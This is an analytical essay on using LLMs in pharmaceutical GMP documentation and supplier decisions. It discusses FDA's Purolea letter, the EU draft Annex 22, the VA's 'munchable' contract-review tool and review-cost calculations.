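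A check that would find the gap starts from the rules. Someone who knows GMP lists what it requires for the product, then looks for evidence that the firm has met each requirement. For Purolea's products, the list could have begun like this:

| Requirement | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Validate the process before distributing the drug | A validation plan and report |
| Test each batch for harmful microbes where necessary | A test in the specification and a result for every batch |
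| Test each ingredient for identity | A laboratory record for every delivery |
| Confirm that suppliers' test results are reliable | The firm's own tests, repeated at intervals |
| Review batch records before release | The quality unit's dated signature on every record |

Based on FDA's findings, Purolea would have had little or no evidence for any of the five rows. A reviewer using this list could have found that out without reading the AI-written text.

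Someone with the right knowledge has to make the list. FDA based the validation requirement on 21 CFR 211.100, which calls for written procedures designed to assure a drug's quality but does not use the term "process validation". A beginner who built the list by copying phrases from that section would leave process validation out. A current LLM would almost certainly mention it if asked what a company must do before selling a drug, but may not if asked only for a batch record. Using a second LLM to look for gaps is also risky, since the seven planted errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's experiment were all deletions.

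FDA's letter recommends a check of this kind, an audit by a qualified consultant if Purolea resumes production. The audit would cover all six systems into which FDA divides a drug factory: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory controls. The audit matters because approval by the quality unit would not have been enough on its own. The unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records, so its approval would have assigned responsibility for the AI's documents but would probably not have caught what they lacked.

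### What draft Annex 22 covers

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines covers computerised systems. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group decided while revising Annex 11 that AI should have its own annex. The group drafted it with PIC/S, an association of inspection authorities with members well beyond the EU, so other countries may adopt the final text too. The European Commission published the draft for consultation in July 2025.

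PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to AI in "critical" applications, which it defines as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, it allows only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. LLMs "should not be used" in them. In other applications, people with adequate qualifications and training must be responsible for ensuring that an LLM's outputs suit their intended use.

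Using an LLM to decide whether a batch is fit for sale would clearly be critical, and using one to tidy the wording of a canteen notice would not. Many documents fall between these two cases. In its consultation comments, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that the draft never explains what counts as a "direct" impact. ISPE expects companies to interpret the term too cautiously, but they could also interpret it too loosely, because a company that labels a use non-critical avoids both the ban and most of the testing.

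The testing rules cover conventional models, such as the classifiers that screen condition reports. For an LLM in a non-critical use, a company "may" consider the same principles where they apply. The rules also matter for LLMs because EMA is considering whether to allow them in critical uses under suitable controls, and the existing rules are an obvious starting point for those controls.

### Monitoring the reviewer

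Clause 3.3 applies when a person uses a model's output to make a decision and the company has tested the model less because a person is involved. The company must include that person's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor the person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under Clause 10.5, the company should keep records of the reviews. A person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

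Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as a trade in which a company can test the model less if it monitors the reviewer more. Aviation's tool rule similarly lets a company check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. The European draft improves on that rule by calling for evidence about the person doing the checking.

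The word "consistent" is a weak point, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. A useful test has to measure how many errors each reviewer catches. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, suggests testing whether a reviewer under realistic time pressure can spot problems such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, or an altered fact. A company would learn much more from these tests than from a certificate from a general AI course, but it would need many test cases. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 49 to 94 percent.

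Drapeau, who sells advice on this kind of qualification, would approve a reviewer only for one task with one version of one system. If the provider updates the LLM, the company has to consider whether the approval still holds. He compares this to how makers of sterile drugs test their filling lines. Staff run the line under realistic conditions with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and the test fails if microbes later grow in the containers. This tests the people and the equipment together. A company could test an LLM and its reviewer the same way by measuring the rate of errors that remain after both have done their work.

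Reviewers can check every output carefully and still miss a pattern across them. Bhandari advised a European company whose AI tool classified deviations (departures from an approved procedure) by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later compared the results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when it didn't find them, although some of the deviations should have been rated high-risk.

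Bhandari does not name the company or say how many ratings were wrong, so the case can't be used to calculate an error rate. It does show a type of error that is hard to catch when reviewing one output at a time. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. It could also compare the share of high-risk ratings across sites every month, which would take little effort and would have exposed the problem earlier.

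### No worse than the process it replaces

Under clause 4.3, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The company therefore has to know how well its people do the job now, but Drapeau says most organisations have never measured that. EPRI likewise had only anecdotal figures for the accuracy of nuclear screening committees.

If quality staff misclassify about 2 percent of deviations, a company has to recheck about 750 of their decisions to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Small manufacturers may not classify that many deviations in several years.

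IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) accepts that companies must measure human performance if AI is to meet the same standard. IFPMA, which represents large drug companies, complains that regulators may hold digital tools to higher standards than people because the tools are less familiar to them. ISPE objects that AI can change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. That will sometimes be true, but a company can usually still compare the share of wrong results before and after it adopts AI.

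As with the condition reports, an average can hide a group in which the model does badly. Suppose people misclassify 3 percent of deviations at every site. A model misclassifies 1 percent of 900 deviations at a sterile site and 20 percent of 100 at a packaging site. Its overall error rate is 2.9 percent, so it passes on the average, even though its error rate at the packaging site is nearly seven times that of the staff. The draft lets companies set separate criteria for such groups, and they should do so wherever they use a model on unfamiliar material.

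Clause 4.3 also seems to compare the model alone with the old process, even when a person will review the model's output. If staff are wrong 2 percent of the time and a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the model fails. But if a reviewer catches three-quarters of the model's errors and adds none, 1.25 percent of the results will be wrong, fewer than under the old process. Comparing whole processes would be fairer, provided the company has measured the share of errors the reviewer catches instead of assuming it.

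Clause 9.2 is a mild form of confidence threshold. A classification model should have a threshold setting so that it answers only when suitable, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when its confidence is "very low". The draft gives no number, and "very low" is a poor guide for an important decision. In EPRI's example, releasing a report loses $150 on average even at 90 percent confidence, which few people would call very low.

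When the tool at the packaging site was given text it had not been trained on, it should have returned "undecided" and passed the case to a person instead of rating the risk low. This works only if the confidence score falls when the material is unfamiliar, but an LLM's score may stay high even when its answer is wrong.

### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. According to meeting notes from EMA (2026), the draft received about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the main themes was opposition to a categorical ban on technologies such as LLMs. Many respondents wanted the limits to depend on the use, the risk and the controls.

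ISPE made the same argument at length. It asked EMA to allow LLMs in critical applications when a company can justify their use, and objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical. International guidance already sorts manufacturing models into three levels of impact on product quality, and ISPE wants the annex to build on those levels.

ISPE also called clause 10.5 too prescriptive. It suggested that experts could review only the outputs that automated monitoring flags as unusual, instead of every output. This would save a lot of time, but it would miss errors that look normal, and every rating at the packaging site looked normal. A company that reviews only flagged outputs therefore also needs to audit a sample of the others, which ISPE's comment does not mention.

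EMA has been open to changing the ban but has not promised to. Brendan Cuddy chairs the working group behind the draft. In an interview with O'Connell (2026), published in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, he said the drafters have to decide whether to stop sorting models by whether their output varies, and instead consider their effect on product quality and patient safety and how companies can reduce the risk.

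EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was an open session with outside experts, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, which were mostly about guardrails (controls around a model that block or flag bad outputs). EMA asked how reliably guardrails can stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight companies still need when they use them. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

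Industry experts led the sessions. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to people from ISPE, the Parenteral Drug Association or EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation. They know the factories well, but industry associations had already asked EMA for more freedom to use LLMs. EMA also invited academics and regulators, and the drafters could weigh the industry's case on the private second day.

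EMA said in February 2026 that it expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of the year. By August, according to Drapeau, the working group planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ban on LLMs in critical uses is therefore still a proposal, and the final text may not include it.

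### A ban or limits based on risk

Drapeau sets out the technical case for a ban, although he does not argue for one. He picks four of the draft's requirements that an LLM would struggle to meet:

| Requirement in the draft | Difficulty for an LLM |
|---|---|
| The developers must not have used the test data in training | The manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data |
| The company records which features of the input led to a decision | The LLM's explanation of its answer may not match how it reached it |
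| The company logs confidence scores and sets a threshold | The score may not track factual accuracy |
| The company controls every change to the model | The provider may change it without notice |

A company can address two of these problems by testing the LLM on the company's own unpublished records, which the provider is unlikely to have seen, and by running a frozen model on its own computers. The other two are harder. If nobody can tell why an LLM chose a value or how confident it should be in it, the company has to rely on checking the value.

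Variable output is a weaker reason for a ban, since people's output varies too. Drug companies already use laboratory tests on living cells, which give variable results, and they control these tests by setting limits and monitoring the results.

The better argument for a ban is that some errors are hard to detect and could badly harm patients, a combination EMA raised in its questions to the experts. If reviewers miss a quarter or more of the errors and no later test would reveal them, human review may not make the use safe enough. Automation bias adds to the risk, and even IFPMA accepts that human oversight tends to erode and that LLMs' human-like text may make the problem more common.

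Compliance with a ban is also easier to inspect. IFPMA notes that inspectors have limited time and that judging an AI system takes deep technical knowledge, and it concludes that inspectors need training. Until they have it, they can check whether a company uses an LLM for a task far more easily than whether the company's risk assessment is sound.

However, a ban applies no matter how a company uses the LLM. Suppose a quality unit reviews completed batch records as it always has, then runs an LLM over them to look for missing entries. The LLM can raise false alarms, but it doesn't weaken the human review if people still do it with the same care. The draft would probably forbid this because reviewing batch records is critical, even though the extra check could make patients safer. The ban also leaves in place whatever errors people make today, which few companies have measured.

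Supporters of risk-based limits still have to show that companies can measure the risk. ISPE says there are better measures for LLMs than the traditional ones, including calibration, relevance and logical coherence. Calibration is useful here, but relevance and coherence are not much help, since a batch record can have both and still give the wrong mixing time. Neither ISPE's comments nor IFPMA's paper includes data on how often LLMs make such errors in manufacturing documents or how often reviewers catch them.

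On this evidence, a risk-based limit seems better than a complete ban, if it is strict where an error would be serious and hard to detect. Before using an LLM for such work, a company should have to show how often its reviewers catch errors, and a company that can't show this would in effect be banned from using one.

### One batch record template under both rules

Suppose a company makes an antiseptic cream in 500-kilogram batches, 30 times a year. It asks an LLM to draft the master production record from the validation report and an older record for 100-kilogram batches. The draft gives the mixing time for the small batch, 15 minutes, instead of the validated 45 minutes for the large one. It also leaves out the step where staff take a sample to test for microbes.

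If the company approves this draft, both errors will affect all 30 batches. Tests on the finished cream may not reveal poor mixing if the samples come from a well-mixed part of the tank.

| | FDA | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| May an LLM draft the template? | Yes | Only if this use is non-critical |
| Who answers for it? | The quality unit, which must review and clear it | A qualified, trained person, if the use is allowed |
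| Can parts of it skip review? | No, if FDA applies its demand to Purolea generally | Not clear for non-critical uses |
| Must the company test the LLM first? | The Purolea letter does not ask for it | Optional for non-critical uses |

Whether the European rule lets the company use an LLM to write the mixing time depends on how "direct" is read. A strict reading forbids it because the mixing time affects product quality. The company may use the LLM on a looser reading, since the LLM affects only a draft and the product depends on what the quality unit approves. The text doesn't make clear which reading is right. If EMA moves to risk-based limits, the company could probably use the LLM with enough controls, and the two regulators' rules would be much closer.

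US regulations also require two people to sign a master production record. Under 21 CFR 211.186, one person prepares the record and a second checks it independently. When an LLM writes the draft, the first person also becomes a reviewer. If both people then read the same fluent text from top to bottom, they may miss the same errors, and the record will have two signatures but not the independent check that the rule is meant to ensure.

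The company can avoid this by giving the two people different tasks. The first writes down the important values from the validation report, such as quantities, temperatures and times, and then compares them with the draft. Checking 20 values at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, and it exposes the 15-minute mixing time. The second starts from a list of what GMP and the product's specification require and looks for the step that meets each requirement, which reveals the missing microbe sample.

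A company that sells in both markets could also have ordinary software copy the critical values from the validation report and let the LLM write only the wording around them. The strict reading of the European rules might still prohibit this, because an instruction can give the right mixing time but omit when to add an ingredient. Until the final annex defines "direct impact", the company should record why it considers the remaining text non-critical and be prepared for an inspector to disagree.

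## Rejecting a supplier on an AI recommendation

Engineering firms approve suppliers before buying from them, to try to avoid Purolea's mistake of relying on suppliers' unverified certificates. A firm checks a new supplier's certificates and finances, often audits its factory, and may inspect the first delivery closely. It then adds the supplier to an approved list, usually with a limited scope, such as stainless steel valves from one factory.

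ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, requires firms to set criteria for selecting, monitoring and re-evaluating suppliers. AS9100D, the 2016 edition of the aerospace version, also requires them to define who has the authority to change a supplier's approval status. When a supplier delivers faulty parts, the firm usually asks it to find and fix the cause. If that doesn't work, the firm may narrow the supplier's approval or remove the supplier from its approved list.

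An LLM can help with several of these steps. It can extract the expiry date and factory address from a certificate. The address matters because a certificate for one factory does not cover valves from another. An LLM can also combine delivery records, defect reports and news into a risk score, or recommend approval or rejection. A risk score is a judgement about the supplier, whereas a confidence score concerns the LLM's own output, so an LLM can give a supplier a risk score of 90 out of 100 with almost no evidence.

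Some rejections also harm a supplier more than others. A supplier loses one order when a firm turns down its valve. If the firm removes it from the approved list, it loses all future orders from that firm, and a government ban can put it out of business.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used an LLM to flag contracts it might cancel. This was procurement rather than engineering, and most of the suppliers were already working for the VA. But the tool both extracted information and made recommendations, as a supplier review at an engineering firm would, and its prompts are public.

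In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. On 17 March, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, sent the software engineer Sahil Lavingia to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He had no experience in government or health care. He finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing VA's contracts on his second day, according to ProPublica (2025), an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel them.

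The tool's model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second pass, it classified the contract as munchable or not, based mainly on whether the work directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do it instead. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that VA already had a contract for.

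The model incorrectly extracted a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes used an outdated version of the contract. These errors would have been easy to find, because the identical values stand out in a sorted list and total about $37 billion, more than half of the $67 billion VA had in contracts. The extraction was also unnecessary, because a public database already held the correct values.

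Better extraction would not have fixed all the problems with the recommendations. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" for every field, but still treated the contract as administrative support and labelled it "munchable". A simple rule outside the LLM could have blocked any recommendation with missing fields and sent the contract to a person.

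In another case, the model's output described a service as essential for accurate medical records and billing, but flagged it because it was administrative. The model also marked more than 500 contracts as work that VA could do itself, although VA had a hiring freeze. The contracts did not mention the freeze, so someone would have had to supply that fact even if the model had read every page.

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt when they thought the tool was too lenient. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none with contracts it had flagged wrongly. Current models would read these documents far better, but a prompt corrected only for missed contracts would still bias them towards recommending cancellation.

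### What VA staff reviewed and what VA cancelled

Lavingia said VA cancelled no contract "without human review". He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and said they later corrected the errors in contract values. He also said he would never recommend that anyone simply do what his code suggested. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He called the effort a "commonsense precedent". In an earlier statement, quoted in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), he described the process as a "deliberative, multi-level review".

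The order of events makes it hard to judge how much influence the tool had:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Officials receive 1,049 contract actions to review in under 11 hours |
| 25 February | VA announces nearly $2 billion in cancellations |
| 26 February | VA halts them after its health staff object |
| 5 March | VA begins cancelling 585 contracts |
| 17 March | Lavingia arrives at VA |
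| 18 March | He finishes the first version of the tool |

The harshest deadlines therefore came before the LLM. If 30 officials had shared the February list, they would have had about 19 minutes for each item, including the time to get a senior official's approval. Some offices did not finish, and VA advisers and DOGE staff ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog account of a VA inspector general's report. VA had a questionnaire to help staff decide which contracts mattered, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly. One employee told ProPublica they had only a few hours to defend a service. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters.

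People also made serious errors without an LLM. A VA dashboard listed one $74 million contract action at more than $21 billion. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA first valued the contracts it ended at a total of $120.9 billion. Yet VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts, according to *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026). An organisation can follow the formal steps for ending a contract without giving anyone enough time to judge whether to end it.

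The inspector general found that VA had terminated 435 contracts, worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 contract actions. Mordowanec (2026) reports in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* that VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on the LLM's list. One was to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research, and another was to provide tools to measure and improve nursing care.

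An overlap of two dozen contracts doesn't show that the tool caused those cancellations, because DOGE staff had drawn up their own list before Lavingia arrived. *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* (Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine, 2025) reports that VA had already lost patience with the group. Lavingia identified more than 4,000 potential new cuts, but "nobody seemed to listen". If so, people rejected nearly all of the LLM's recommendations, though perhaps for political reasons rather than because they had checked them. VA has not published the reviewers' decisions on the flagged contracts, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate.

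The clearest evidence that review worked comes from February, when the acting head of VA's health service identified more than 100 cuts that could harm clinical trials, cancer care or suicide prevention, and emailed senior officials within two hours of the announcement asking them to reconsider. VA later revived at least 35 cancelled contracts. People who knew what the contracts were for could quickly recognise the dangerous cuts, but VA's leaders listened to them only after announcing the cuts.

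Responsibility was less clear. Many VA employees told ProPublica they could not tell who made the final decision to end a contract.

### Supplier risk models in US defence

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) provides a case closer to engineering. It buys parts and supplies for the armed forces and uses models to identify suppliers that might deliver counterfeit, faulty or overpriced items. DLA staff say one model takes into account suppliers' behaviour, past performance and patterns of fraud. The agency does not describe these models as LLMs.

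*Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (Roberts, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the models had analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 as potentially high-risk. Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, cites one success, in which the models' output prompted an investigation. The supplier, which had claimed that its weapon parts from Turkey were American, pleaded guilty.

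He gives no error rate, but a flag on 44 percent of vendors is far too broad to justify rejecting them. Suppose 2 percent of the 43,000 vendors, or 860, sold bad parts, and the models flagged every one. About 95 percent of the flagged vendors would still have sold no bad parts. Staff can use a flag like this to decide where to look, and the Turkish case suggests that this sometimes works.

A government contracting officer makes the final decision. *Business Decision Analytics (BDA) dashboard*, a rule in the agency's purchasing directive, makes the dashboard optional and preserves the officer's authority and responsibilities. The officer may not base a decision on the dashboard's data alone.

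A separate Pentagon system scores suppliers on three years of performance data and ten risk factors. It ranks the scores against one another and assigns each supplier one of five colours, according to SPRS's *Supplier Risk*. A supplier's colour therefore depends partly on how other suppliers perform, so it doesn't give the probability of a bad delivery. Since 2023, most defence solicitations have required the contracting officer to consider these scores, according to National Law Review. A DLA officer must consider the scores but still needs other grounds to reject a supplier.

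The agency's automated system for small purchases has a more precise review threshold. It rejects bidders on its own only if the government has already banned or suspended them. If the lowest bidder is on a watch list for some other reason, the system passes the offer to a person, who decides whether the bidder is fit for the contract. An engineering firm could copy this rule by letting software block suppliers that a named person has already removed from the approved list, and holding every new rejection for review.

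### What the law gives a rejected supplier

Public buyers owe suppliers more than private ones do, and the protection depends on the kind of rejection:

| Decision | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|
| US debarment, a ban on new federal contracts, generally for up to three years | Written reasons, 30 days to respond, and a hearing if important facts are in dispute |
| US finding that a bidder is not fit for one contract | Usually no right to respond first, but the officer must refer a small business's case to the Small Business Administration, which can overrule the finding |
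| US termination for convenience | Written notice, and time to claim costs |
| EU exclusion for misconduct or poor past performance | A chance to prove that it has put things right, and reasons if the buyer disagrees |
| EU rejection of a bid that misses the specification | A summary of the reasons, normally at least ten days before the buyer signs with the winner |
| Rejection by a private company | Whatever the contract or the company's own procedure provides |

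Under subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government must prove its case for debarment by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not), unless a conviction or civil judgment already settles the matter. A risk score would be weak evidence because it does not identify anything the supplier did. However, a supplier can lose access to new contracts without advance notice, because the exclusion begins as soon as the government suspends it or proposes to debar it.

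An agency can't avoid these rules by repeatedly finding the same supplier unfit. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), military contracting officers denied contracts to a company because an audit had questioned its integrity. The company learned of the charge only afterwards. A federal appeals court held that the government should have told the company about the charge and let it respond. An LLM's report that a supplier falsified a test certificate would raise the same issue if a public buyer acted on it without telling the supplier.

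VA's contractors had less protection, because termination for convenience lets the government end a contract whenever doing so is in its interest. The contracting officer sends a written notice, and the contractor generally has up to a year to submit a settlement proposal, according to *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, a report on another department by GAO, Congress's auditor. The contractor can dispute the amount but has no right to contest the decision before it takes effect.

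In the EU, Article 57 of the public procurement directive (2014/24/EU) lets a supplier respond to a ground for exclusion with evidence of "self-cleaning". The supplier has to show that it has paid or agreed to pay for the damage, helped investigators establish the facts, and changed its staff, organisation or technology to prevent a repeat. There are exceptions, such as when a court has barred the supplier by a final judgment. The buyer must weigh this evidence, so it can't have an LLM reject every supplier that has a past conviction or a terminated contract. The valve supplier did nothing wrong, so self-cleaning doesn't help it. It needs the reason for the rejection so that it can point to the 300°F row.

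EU data protection law adds little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual, so a valve manufacturer can't invoke it. A freelance welding inspector who trades under their own name might be able to. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a firm that nearly always follows an LLM's score for an individual might not avoid Article 22 by adding a human sign-off.

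The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for a list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring workers and assessing people's creditworthiness. Choosing corporate suppliers is not on the list. A tool that selects self-employed inspectors could fall under the employment category, depending on how the firm uses it. Most engineering suppliers can demand only what procurement law or the contract allows, whether or not the buyer used AI.

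### The cost of reviewing a rejection

Suppose a review of the LLM's recommendation to reject the valve supplier costs $400 and has a 60 percent chance of catching an error. A wrong rejection costs the buyer $200,000, because the next supplier charges more and delivers three months later. The review pays for itself if the chance that the recommendation is wrong is above 400 ÷ (0.6 × 200,000), or 0.33 percent.

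To justify skipping the review, the firm would have to show that the LLM's error rate is lower than that. Suppose the firm tests the LLM on n cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, which takes about 3 ÷ p cases when p is small.

The table compares the rejection with an ordinary extraction, a dimension copied from a drawing. All the costs and detection rates are invented.

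| | Supplier rejection | Extracted dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $400 | $20 |
| Loss from an error | $200,000 | $500 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| Review pays above an error chance of | 0.33% | 4.4% |
| Test cases without an error needed to skip review | about 900 | about 68 |

A firm that considers 60 rejections a year would need 15 years to collect 900 cases, and its LLM would change many times before then. Checking the cases at $400 each would cost $360,000, as much as reviewing every rejection for those 15 years. The test would also need better reviewers than the firm has. If the reviewers miss 40 percent of the errors, the firm would need about 1,500 cases in which they find no errors.

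Even an LLM that is wrong in only one case in 1,000 would probably fail the test, because it has only a 41 percent chance of getting through 900 cases without an error. A rule to review every rejection is much easier to defend, because the firm doesn't have to prove that errors are rarer than one in 300.

Checking the 68 cases for the dimension costs $1,360, and a busy firm could collect them in days. If the firm extracts 10,000 dimensions a year and 2 percent are wrong, reviewing them all would cost $200,000 and prevent $90,000 in losses. The firm would do better to release them without reviewing each one and audit a sample.

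But this holds only while an error in a dimension costs about $500. If the LLM uses an extracted value to reject a supplier, an error in it can cost $200,000. A $20 check that catches 90 percent of errors would be worth its cost if the chance of an error were above 0.011 percent, and the firm would need about 27,000 error-free cases to justify skipping it. The threshold should therefore depend on what the firm will do with an extraction. Most pressure ratings in a data package could go unreviewed, but an expert should check the one the rejection depends on.

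The $200,000 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. For a rough comparison, Bureaucracy Times reports that 150 of the 267 terminated VA contracts with a settlement cost the government nothing, and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total, an average of roughly $91,000. These figures leave out the value of the lost services. If the valve buyer could switch to an equally good supplier for $20,000, review would pay for itself only above 3.3 percent, and 90 cases would be enough to justify skipping it.

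However, the formula counts only the buyer's losses. A small manufacturer might lose its largest customer through an error that costs the buyer almost nothing. A firm that sets its threshold by the formula alone will tend to review too few rejections of suppliers it can easily replace, so a fair process has to give those suppliers a way to respond.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

A firm that reviews only rejections can miss most of the LLM's errors, because approvals usually far outnumber rejections. Suppose an LLM assesses 500 suppliers and recommends approving 450 and rejecting 50. If 2 percent of the approvals and 10 percent of the rejections are wrong, it makes nine wrong approvals and five wrong rejections. Reviewers who see only the rejections and catch 60 percent of the errors among them will correct three of the 14 errors.

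Even if a wrong approval also costs only $200,000, a 2 percent chance of error is six times the break-even level. Reviewing the 450 approvals would cost $180,000 and prevent about $1.08 million in losses. A wrong approval can cost far more if a valve fails under pressure and injures someone. Inspecting the valves on arrival may not help, because inspectors usually compare a delivery with the order, and a valve ordered with too low a rating will match it.

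A firm is also more likely to discover a wrong approval than a wrong rejection. Late deliveries, failed inspections or leaks may eventually expose a bad supplier, but a firm that rejects a good supplier buys nothing from it and never finds out how good its valves would have been. The firm's records will therefore contain some wrong approvals and almost no wrong rejections, however many of each it made.

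A firm that adjusts its LLM using these records will keep making it stricter, which reduces the errors the firm can see but adds some that it can't. Something similar happened with the VA prompts. The people refining the tool noticed contracts it had failed to flag, but the staff who depended on the flagged contracts had no part in writing the instructions.

To find wrong rejections, the firm can have an expert who hasn't seen the LLM's answer reassess a random share of rejected suppliers. For parts that are safe to test, it can also place small trial orders with some rejected suppliers. Both methods cost money, and a trial order reveals little about rare defects.

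Giving the supplier the reason is cheaper and will often work better. The valve maker knows its ratings and has a strong motive to check them. If the firm's reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong rejections and suppliers successfully challenge 80 percent of the rest, the firm corrects 92 percent of them. The 80 percent is an assumption, realistic only if the notice includes a fact the supplier can check. A supplier can find the error in a minute if the notice reads "Rated 170 psig at 300°F, below the required 200," but not if it reads "high risk, 87 out of 100." The firm also needs an expert to judge the replies, since rightly rejected suppliers will object too.

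The firm has to find wrong approvals itself, because suppliers' replies won't expose them. In public procurement, a losing bidder can sometimes challenge the winner's bid, but losing bidders at a private firm rarely see enough of the winner's documents to do so. The firm could review every approval of a safety-critical part and a random share of the others.

Comparing the valve's rating with the table before the firm sends a rejection or an approval would cost $20 and catch a mistake in either one.
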